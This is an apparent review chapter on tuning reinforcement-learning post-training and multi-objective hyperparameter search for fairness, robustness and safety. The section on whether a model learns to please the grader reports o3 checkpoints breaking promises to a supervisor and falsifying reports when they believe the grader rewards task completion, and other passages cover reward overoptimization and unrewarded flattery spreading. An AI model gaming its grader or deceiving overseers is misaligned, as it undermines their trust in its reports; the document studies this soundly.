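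Reinforcement learning then updates a policy π, the model that writes the answers. The classic objective rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the starting model π₀:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy produces more answers that the starting model would rarely produce. The reward model was trained on few such answers, so its scores are least reliable for them.

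β sets how much reward a given distance must earn. For a single prompt, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Take two answers that were equally likely at the start, one of which scores a point higher. With β = 1, the policy picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so if the extra point was a mistake by the reward model, the policy makes that mistake almost every time.

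Besides β, teams usually tune the learning rate, the number of steps, the clipping range and the number of answers per prompt. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a range of 0.2, raising the probability beyond 1.2 times its old value no longer improves the objective. Many methods use the average reward of a prompt's answers as the baseline for scoring each one. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and the rewards are +1 and −1, the average is −0.5, so a correct answer scores +1.5 and a wrong one −0.5.

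A lower β, a higher learning rate, more steps and looser clipping all tend to move the policy further from its starting point. Tuning them therefore largely means choosing how far it moves, usually based on the average reward on held-out prompts, the share of problems solved or a win rate. Population-based post-training used such a validation score as its fitness.

### Beta without a reward model

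Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

A 90% preference for y₁ requires the bracketed term to reach 2.2/β, which is 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. A lower β therefore means a much larger change in the model's probabilities for the same preference.

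The best β varies by model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that a smaller β could improve the win rate of a model built on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model, despite a higher KL divergence. They suspect that staying close to a weak starting model does little good. Their method, also called SimPO, drops the starting model from the loss. It defines the reward as β times the average log-probability per token, and a second setting, γ, is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's.

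### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized too far against an imperfect reward. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and recorded the true reward, meaning the 6-billion-parameter model's score.

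They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the true reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

best-of-n: a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

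reinforcement learning: a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1)

The proxy score has no such peak. Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. Here is an invented best-of-n example with a = 1, b = 0.28 and a proxy score equal to d. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n:

| Answers drawn (n) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
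| 64 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.78 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.36 |

A tuner that uses only the proxy score picks 60,000 and gets less than half the true reward available at 64. In reinforcement learning with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the true reward peaks at d = e², a KL divergence of about 55, and falls back to zero at a divergence of about 403. The proxy score would keep rising with more steps or a lower β, so the tuner would choose values at the edge of the search space. The amount of overoptimization would then depend on where someone had set that edge, probably without intending to control it.

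Plain noise in the reward model would do less harm. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the true reward, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The tuner would overestimate the improvement, but the highest-scoring setting would still be the best one. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a different kind of error that becomes serious under strong optimization.

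True reward was higher when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not the true reward. Its effect on the true reward resembled stopping the run early, so in these experiments tuning β was much like tuning the number of steps. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly left the other settings at their defaults.

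### What later work confirms and revises

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates are used in place of the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

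Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K allow a gain of no more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the policy further adds nothing and risks overoptimization. Data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root grows by only 40%.

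They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable reward. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about as well, so the data are stronger evidence against much faster growth than for the exact curve.

The result suggests that teams should retune β as they collect more preference data. More data supports moving further from the starting model, so a β chosen with a small dataset may be too strict for a large one. But the tests only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the rule still needs to be tested in policy training.

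Some large-scale training has dropped the KL penalty. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) train on mathematics without it, in line with several company reports. An automatic checker grades the final answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit, though a checker can also have flaws.

### Judges that favor length

Judges have biases too, although a judge win rate looks more independent than a reward score. They can favor the answer they read first or text like their own, and they tend to prefer longer answers. In AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark with 805 questions, GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a reference answer also written by GPT-4 Turbo.

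The benchmark's length-controlled win rate is meant to remove the advantage of longer answers. A logistic model predicts the judge's choice from the two models, the question and the difference in length. The program then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose that for one question the length term is 0.6 and the other terms sum to −0.2. The raw probability of winning is σ(0.4), or 60%, and the corrected probability is σ(−0.2), or 45%.

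The correction can change which method wins. Meng and colleagues report these percentages for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. CPO is another method that trains on preference pairs, and Arena-Hard is a second benchmark, which does not correct for length:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
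| CPO | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

CPO beats DPO on the raw win rate but loses to it after the correction. It also beats SimPO on Arena-Hard, and Meng and colleagues note that its answers are on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

Summing a reward over tokens instead of averaging it can also shorten a model's answers. In one experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with the summed reward wrote answers of about 30 characters. With the averaged reward, answers stayed at about 79 characters, near the original length, and the policy moved only a sixth as far in KL divergence.

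Even with a perfect length correction, win rate does not measure abilities that the benchmark's questions do not test. Starting from a fine-tuned Mistral base model, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.4% to 21.5%, but the score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 28.1% to 22.2%. KTO, another method, raised the mathematics score to 38.5% but the win rate to only 13.1%. A search based on win rate alone would choose SimPO despite the drop in mathematics.

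### Tuning on the benchmark

Meng and colleagues argue that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little, and they searched settings for every method they compared. For SimPO, the chosen learning rate ranged from 3e-7 to 1e-6 across four starting models, and γ from 0.3 to 1.6. They say they report each baseline's best performance and don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning, so they apparently chose the settings using the same benchmarks they reported.

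SimPO's settings also do not carry over easily to new data. *Dr. SoW* (2024) cites the method's instability as a reason to search again for each preference dataset. It tried β values of 10 and 18, while Meng and colleagues had searched only 2 and 2.5.

The ranges that Meng and colleagues list allow up to 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. A gap like that can reverse a close comparison. Suppose every setting of method A has a true win rate of 20.5% and every setting of method B has one of 20.0%. With 805 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard errors too high, and the best of 48 is 2.23 too high:

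A: 20.5 + 1.63 × 1.4 ≈ 22.8

B: 20.0 + 2.23 × 1.4 ≈ 23.1

The worse method wins because it had more attempts. Real differences between settings add to this effect. If the settings' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 48 random settings is about 1.8 points better than the best of 12. That improvement is real, but it comes from the extra search rather than the method.

SimPO's lead probably does not come from its larger search. The search for R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, also covered up to 48 combinations, and SimPO beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points in all four length-controlled comparisons. Neighboring settings in a grid also tend to score alike, so searching 48 combinations raises the best score less than 48 independent attempts would. A smaller lead over DPO would have been much harder to interpret.

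### Extrapolating reward curves

Reinforcement-learning settings also suffer from scale error, because the ones that lead early often lose later. Khatri and colleagues try to predict the later result by fitting a curve to the first part of each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ the starting score. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. For an invented example, let both settings start at 30% with B = 1.5. Setting X has a ceiling of 55% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and setting Y has 61% and 3,000:

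| GPU-hours | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 4,000 | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| 16,000 | 54.6% | 58.7% |

If a sweep stops at 4,000 GPU-hours, comparing scores favors X, but comparing fitted ceilings favors Y, provided the early points are good enough to estimate those ceilings.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's success rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, generating 16 answers to each. They preferred the option with the higher ceiling, or the more efficient one when the ceilings were about equal. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

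The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, performed predictably over a long run. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours put the maximum success rate at 64.5% and closely matched the score at 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same points predicted that the success rate would eventually reach 100%.

Models trained with larger batches learned more slowly but reached higher ceilings. Changing the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, with the total batch fixed, made almost no difference. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling of an early version from 52% to 61%, but mattered little in the final recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model.

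Such curves can predict results only over a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most runs. Before that, a straight line in the logarithm of compute also fits well, so early data may be of little use for estimating the ceiling. In the paper's tests, both the curve and the line reliably predicted mathematics scores up to twice the compute, but were less accurate for coding and planning.

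Accurate extrapolation also doesn't correct errors in the metric. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on other benchmarks stall while the validation score kept rising. The fitted curve can level off but never fall, so it could not represent the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues found. If it were fitted to a learned reward model's score, it would always predict that more training helps.

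### Whether the model learns to please the grader

One model may do what its developers intended, while another does whatever it believes the grader rewards. Their scores are the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish these models by changing what a model believes about its grader.

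They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

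The checkpoints came from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers or the law, while the balance between the other authorities changed much less. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations, where the increase was smaller and did not appear for every pair of authorities.

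The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The o3 result is evidence about only one hyperparameter, training length. Selecting a checkpoint by reward usually means taking a late one, and in this run the late checkpoint's behavior depended more on its beliefs about the grader. The study did not vary β, the learning rate or the batch size, so it cannot show whether another setting would have reached the same reward with less dependence on those beliefs. It also did not compare heavily tuned runs with untuned ones.

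### Why unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common in training without earning any reward itself. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a flattering tone appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Flattery then appears in 50% of all answers. If an update doubles the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones, correct answers make up two-thirds of the total, and the share with flattery becomes

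2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 40% = 53.3%

The increase of 3.3 points equals the covariance between the trait and each answer's relative growth. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this covariance, the selection term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, to track traits in small language models. In a toy version with a fixed reward function, traits positively correlated with reward rose, negatively correlated ones fell, and a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

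*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis.

This makes the mixture of training tasks a setting that could affect a model's motives as well as its skills. Stronger selection for reward should also strengthen the traits that correlate with it, which is some reason to worry about choosing the number of training steps or β by reward alone. But how much a trait strengthens depends on how it correlates with reward in the particular data. The framework does not imply that a higher learning rate or a lower β always produces more reward-seeking, or provide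 a safe value for either. Evolved reward weights would change the correlations, since they change what earns reward.

### Checks on the score

The simplest check is a held-out reward model, which is used to help choose the settings but never to train the policy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the large reward model had this role, and only its score showed where the proxy had stopped being useful. Choosing among a few dozen runs also exploits a reward model's errors much less than thousands of gradient steps do. But if both reward models were trained on labels from the same annotators, they may both overrate long or confident answers, in which case the held-out score won't reveal the error.

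A separate evaluation judge serves the same purpose for win rates. A team can tune with one judge and report win rates from another, preferably from a different developer and on different questions. Using several benchmarks is not enough, because they may share a judge. Meng and colleagues reported results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but versions of GPT-4 judged all three.

Having people compare answers is the most direct test of which ones users prefer. SimPO's best model, a tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, SimPO raised the Gemma model from 36th to 25th place, which was still much lower than its AlpacaEval 2 result would suggest.

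Human votes are too expensive to collect for every trial in a search. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons, so it makes sense to save human votes for the last few candidates. Users may also prefer an answer that is wrong or that pleases them for bad reasons.

Testing for reward-seeking is even harder. Højmark and colleagues found that a model can recognize a direct test and side with the user because it expects graders to reward that. Their method avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but the coding-style experiments alone required fine-tuning 36 copies of each checkpoint, far too many to repeat for every run in a sweep.

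## Searching for several objectives at once: fairness, robustness and safety

A team that checks fairness or safety only after a search can reject the winner, but it has already used its trials to optimize something else. The team can instead score every trial on several objectives and use all the scores to choose settings. It then needs a way to compare settings when one is more accurate and another is fairer.

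### Dominance and trade-offs

Take objectives for which lower is better. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other setting dominates. Suppose a search has found three settings and scored them on error and on the gap in some outcome between two groups of people:

| Setting | Error | Group gap |
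|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the front. The simplest way to pick one is a weighted sum. With weight w on error and 1 − w on the gap, the scores are

A: 5 − 4w

B: 3.5

C: 1 + 4w

The scores of A and C always add up to 6, so at least one of them is 3 or lower and beats B. No choice of weights therefore selects B, even though many people might prefer it as a compromise. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general limit of weighted sums, which cannot reach the parts of a front that bulge away from the ideal point. If B had scored 2.5 on both objectives, equal weights would have selected it.

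A constraint can select B. If the gap may be at most 4, B and C qualify, and B has the lower error. Lowering the limit to 3 would select C and raising it to 5 would select A, so the outcome depends on a limit that someone has to set before seeing the options.

The search can also return the whole Pareto front, so that a person picks the final setting after seeing the trade-offs between the options. With a weighted sum or a constraint, people choose the weights or the limit beforehand, and the search selects the setting.

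Researchers mostly compare fronts by hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) that a front dominates up to a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (6, 6), A and C together cover an area of 9, and B adds a square of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Moving the reference point to (10, 10) raises the area that only A covers from 2.5 to 12.5, while the area that only B covers stays at 2.25. A distant reference point therefore increases a search's score for finding extreme settings.

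### Adapting Bayesian optimization

Ordinary Bayesian optimization needs a single number to improve. Knowles's *ParEGO*, published in 2006, supplies one by drawing new weights α₁ and α₂ for every trial. It rescales each objective c to run from 0 to 1 and computes

s = max(α₁c₁, α₂c₂) + ρ(α₁c₁ + α₂c₂)

where ρ is a small constant that breaks ties. The program fits its surrogate to s and chooses the next trial by expected improvement, as in a search with one objective. Taking the maximum lets the method reach B. After rescaling, A is at (0, 1), B at (0.625, 0.625) and C at (1, 0). With equal weights and ρ = 0.05, B scores 0.34 and the other two score 0.53. Because the weights keep changing, the trials spread out along the front.

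Expected hypervolume improvement uses a separate surrogate for each objective and calculates how much a candidate would enlarge the dominated area on average. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to land at (3, 3) or at (5.5, 5.5). The good outcome would add 1.75 to the area in the example, and the bad one would add nothing because B dominates it, so the expected improvement is 0.875. According to *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020), this average has an exact formula when the program proposes one trial at a time and models the objectives independently. Otherwise the program can estimate it by random sampling.

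For a constraint, the program multiplies the usual expected improvement by the probability that the candidate meets the limit ε:

cEI(h) = EI(h) · P(c(h) ≤ ε)

*Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces this rule to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998. For example, suppose a safe candidate has an expected improvement of 0.020, a riskier one has 0.023, and the gap between groups must be at most 5 points. If the surrogate predicts a gap of 3 ± 1 points for the safe candidate and 6 ± 2 for the risky one, their chances of meeting the limit are 98% and 31%. Multiplying each expected improvement by the matching chance gives 0.020 and 0.007, so the program now tries the safe candidate.

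### Evidence from fairness

In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) applied the constrained rule to four kinds of small models, including random forests and neural networks. The models predicted income, credit risk or whether a defendant would reoffend. The researchers required the share of positive predictions to differ by at most 5 percentage points between two groups. Until a trial met that limit, their program, FairBO, tried the settings most likely to meet it.

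FairBO found a good model within the fairness limit five times faster than random search, averaged over 10 repetitions of tuning a random forest on the income data. In one example run, ordinary Bayesian optimization kept trying settings that gave accurate but unfair models, and it never found one within the limit. Random search did find one, but its accuracy was about 76.3%, the same as that of a model that gives everyone the most common answer. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, so a fairness limit is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

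Perrone and colleagues also compared FairBO with methods that build fairness into the training of a linear model. With a limit of 10 points, FairBO's error on the income data was 17.5%, compared with 16.4% for the best of these methods and 18.7% and 23.7% for two others. The best method also beat FairBO on the other two datasets, but it works only for certain models and one definition of fairness. All these errors were measured on the validation data that guided the search, so they are probably somewhat too low.

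Two of the three hyperparameter searches discussed here used tables of personal data and handled their objectives with a weighted sum or a constraint. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) used more than 500,000 bank account applications and tried to catch fraud while wrongly refusing fewer than 5% of legitimate applicants. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest rate of wrongful refusal in any age group by the highest, so 100% means equal rates.

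Their tuners maximized α · (fraud caught) + (1 − α) · (fairness). One version of their Hyperband variant, Fairband, kept α at 0.5, and another reset it during the search:

α = 0.5 + 0.5 · (average fairness − average fraud caught)

If the models so far average 30% on fairness and 50% on fraud caught, α falls to 0.4 and fairness gets the larger weight. These are the results on test data, averaged over 15 runs with the same training budget:

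| Tuner | Fraud caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Fairband, automatic α | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| Fair TPE, α = 0.5 | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Compared with Hyperband's models, those chosen with the automatic weight had more than twice the fairness ratio and approved an average of 411 more legitimate older applicants each month, but they missed about 44 more frauds in every thousand. Fixing α at 0.5 led to many more missed frauds, which shows that equal weights need not produce a balanced result. Cruz and colleagues chose a weighted sum because the fronts they had plotted mostly looked convex, so it should have been able to find most of the good compromises.

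In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) searched over architectures as well as training settings for face recognition. They first trained 29 existing architectures in 355 runs on two sets of celebrity photos, CelebA and VGGFace2. Error was the share of photos whose closest match was a different person. Their fairness measure, rank disparity, was the difference between men and women in the average number of photos of other people that ranked ahead of the right person. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its fairness.

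They then combined ParEGO with Hyperband to search 729 variants of the most promising architecture, along with the optimizer, learning rate and loss function. On VGGFace2, the selected model had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the original architecture. This added a point to the front, but the new model did not dominate the original because its error was higher. The gains on CelebA were larger. On its test photos, the new models dominated every existing model with an error below 10%.

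Their most striking figure is a disparity of 0.03 on CelebA. It comes from combining one of the new architectures with an older technique that deliberately mislabels some training photos of the group the model recognizes better. The same technique did badly on the other two architectures from the search:

| Architecture | Error | Disparity | Error, mislabeled | Disparity, mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
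| 000 | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
| 010 | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| 680 | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |

The results are so erratic that the 0.03 is weak evidence that the combination would work again. The evidence for the search itself is stronger, since all three architectures had similar scores without the mislabeling.

### Robustness to shifted and adversarial inputs

A robust model keeps working when its inputs differ from the training data. Dooley and colleagues tested their models on six other face datasets without retraining. On AgeDB, which contains people of widely varying ages, the model from the VGGFace2 search was 80.0% accurate, compared with 71.9% for the best existing architecture they list. The search had not used these datasets, so the better robustness was a side effect.

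A team can make robustness an objective by adding the error on shifted validation data, such as blurred photos, to the search. Each error can then be weighted by the share of that kind of data expected in use, whereas gaps between groups have no such natural weight. Suppose one setting has an error of 4% on clean photos and 20% on blurred ones, and another has 5% and 12%. If a third of the photos in use will be blurred, the expected errors are 9.3% and 7.3%, so the second setting is better.

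Adversarial inputs are harder to include because an attacker chooses them. The objective is the average error after the worst change δ of at most size ε to each input x:

average over x of max error(x + δ), for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Finding the exact worst change to an input is usually infeasible, so a program has to attack each candidate model and report the most harmful change it finds. A weak attack makes the error look too low, and the search may then select models that withstand that attack but not others. Testing the final candidates with a different, stronger attack is therefore worthwhile.

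Karl and colleagues include robustness among the uses of multi-objective tuning. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoXGBoostMC, a tuner that can optimize robustness together with fairness and interpretability.

### Safety in searches for language-model settings

Few published searches over the training settings of language models include a safety measure. The closest case is *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), which tests 108 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes over 1,200 safety examples. It scores each resulting model for unsafe answers on two benchmarks and for refusing harmless requests on a third. These scores do not cover ordinary abilities such as mathematics, and choosing one model still requires deciding how many more needless refusals to accept for one fewer unsafe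 answer.

Searches that score truthfulness or calibration are even harder to find. Adding calibration would often take little extra work, because a team can compute it from the same answers and probabilities it uses to measure accuracy.

More often, researchers measure safety without using the results to choose settings. Han and colleagues, for example, compared harmful answers from models pretrained with different levels of weight decay, but did not use those results to choose the level.

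Multi-objective training is also different from multi-objective search. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the common approach of adding a safety loss to the loss on the user's task:

L = L_task + ρ · L_safety

Gradient descent then reduces the sum, but someone still has to choose ρ. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) instead adapts the data mix during preference training. In its test of helpfulness and harmlessness, training on safety data alone gave a perfect score on a toxic-language benchmark but made the model less helpful. The adaptive methods balanced the two goals better, though giving both datasets equal weight worked about as well.

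Several multi-objective searches do not change how the model is trained. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) tunes systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, with safety as one of four objectives. *MoMHa* (2026) optimizes the software around a model for accuracy, safety and token use.

d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, searched over a small model's system prompt and the settings that control how it picks words. They used NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that ranks candidates by dominance and favors those in sparsely covered parts of the front. Each search ran a population of 20 for 15 generations. It significantly reduced harmful answers and made answers more relevant, but they ran a separate search for each of two prompts and tested the settings on the same prompt. Each harmfulness score came from only five answers, so it could change only in steps of 20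 percentage points.

A Pareto front also depends on the search space. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares different ways of training agents and finds that safer agents were consistently less helpful, with an R² of 0.77. Optimizing for both goals only moved the agents to another point on the same line. Yet some of the models that supplied the training data scored well on both. The necessary behavior was fairly simple: an agent could gather information with its tools and then offer the user clear options without acting on its own. The trade-off may therefore reflect a limit of these training methods rather than a real conflict between safety and helpfulness.

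### Objections to optimizing fairness and safety scores

Weerts and colleagues support automated tuning for fairness but argue that fairness cannot be automated, partly because definitions of it conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect predictions would approve exactly those people, so error rates would be equal across the groups but approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. To approve 50 from each group, the lender would have to refuse 10 people in the first group who would repay and approve 10 in the second who would not.

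Perrone and colleagues used FairBO to impose up to three fairness limits at once, and the models they found became fairer but slightly less accurate. *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022) is therefore not quite right to criticize FairBO as designed for a single definition of fairness. But allowing a gap of 5 points on each measure only works if some useful model can satisfy all the limits, and there may be no such model when the groups differ as much as in the loan example.

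A model can also satisfy a fairness metric without removing the harm. If a bank wrongly refuses 2% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones, raising the younger group's rate to 6% makes the ratio perfect but helps nobody. The 5% limit of Cruz and colleagues would rule this out, and the 411 extra approvals suggest that their models did help older applicants. The ratio alone would not show whether anyone had benefited.

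Small groups make the scores noisy. With 200 legitimate applicants in each of two groups and a true refusal rate of 5% in both, each measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The measured gap then averages about 1.7 points even though the true gap is zero. Selecting for a low measured gap also favors lucky results, so the winner may break the limit on new data. Karl and colleagues warn that noise likewise makes a whole front look too good. On CelebA, one existing face-recognition model was not on the front for the validation photos but was on it for the test photos. *Mind the Gap* (2022) covers how to evaluate fronts when validation and test results differ in this way.

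Every added objective also makes it harder to rule settings out. If 100 random settings have independent scores, on average about 5 are undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four. People can reduce the number of trials by saying in advance which trade-offs they would accept. In tests by Perrone and colleagues, ParEGO found a better overall front than FairBO, but FairBO found better models within the fairness limit.

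Perrone and colleagues prefer a constraint when a law or regulation sets a limit, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates in the United States. Weerts and colleagues answer that this rule covers a narrow part of employment law, and that turning legal principles into a number may make the measurement invalid. They prefer to see the whole Pareto front, partly because people often revise their idea of fairness once they see the options. A constraint makes sense where the limit is settled, but few safety properties of language models have an agreed limit.

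People may also trust an automated result too readily. A team may assume that a tuner's fairness setting uses the right definition of fairness, and fail to look for better data or a remedy outside the model. Dooley and colleagues add that making face recognition less biased does not show that anyone should use it.

The main reply to these objections is that leaving a property out of a search amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The search will then accept any increase in the gap between groups for even the smallest reduction in error. Cruz and colleagues' ordinary tuners in effect did this, and their models refused legitimate applicants in one age group about three times as often as in another. Microsoft AI's weighted target for its data mixture has no safety term either, though later training can still change how safe the model is. Weerts and colleagues accept much of this reply, writing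 that limited fairness metrics "will often be better than ignoring fairness entirely."

Giving a bad metric a positive weight can do more harm than giving it no weight. If a harmfulness score counts every refusal as safe, a search that weights it heavily will favor models that refuse everything. A team that doubts its metric can record the score for every trial, discard clear failures and have people examine the rest. The extra measurements usually need far less compute than the training runs, and they leave the team with alternatives if the most accurate model is unacceptable.
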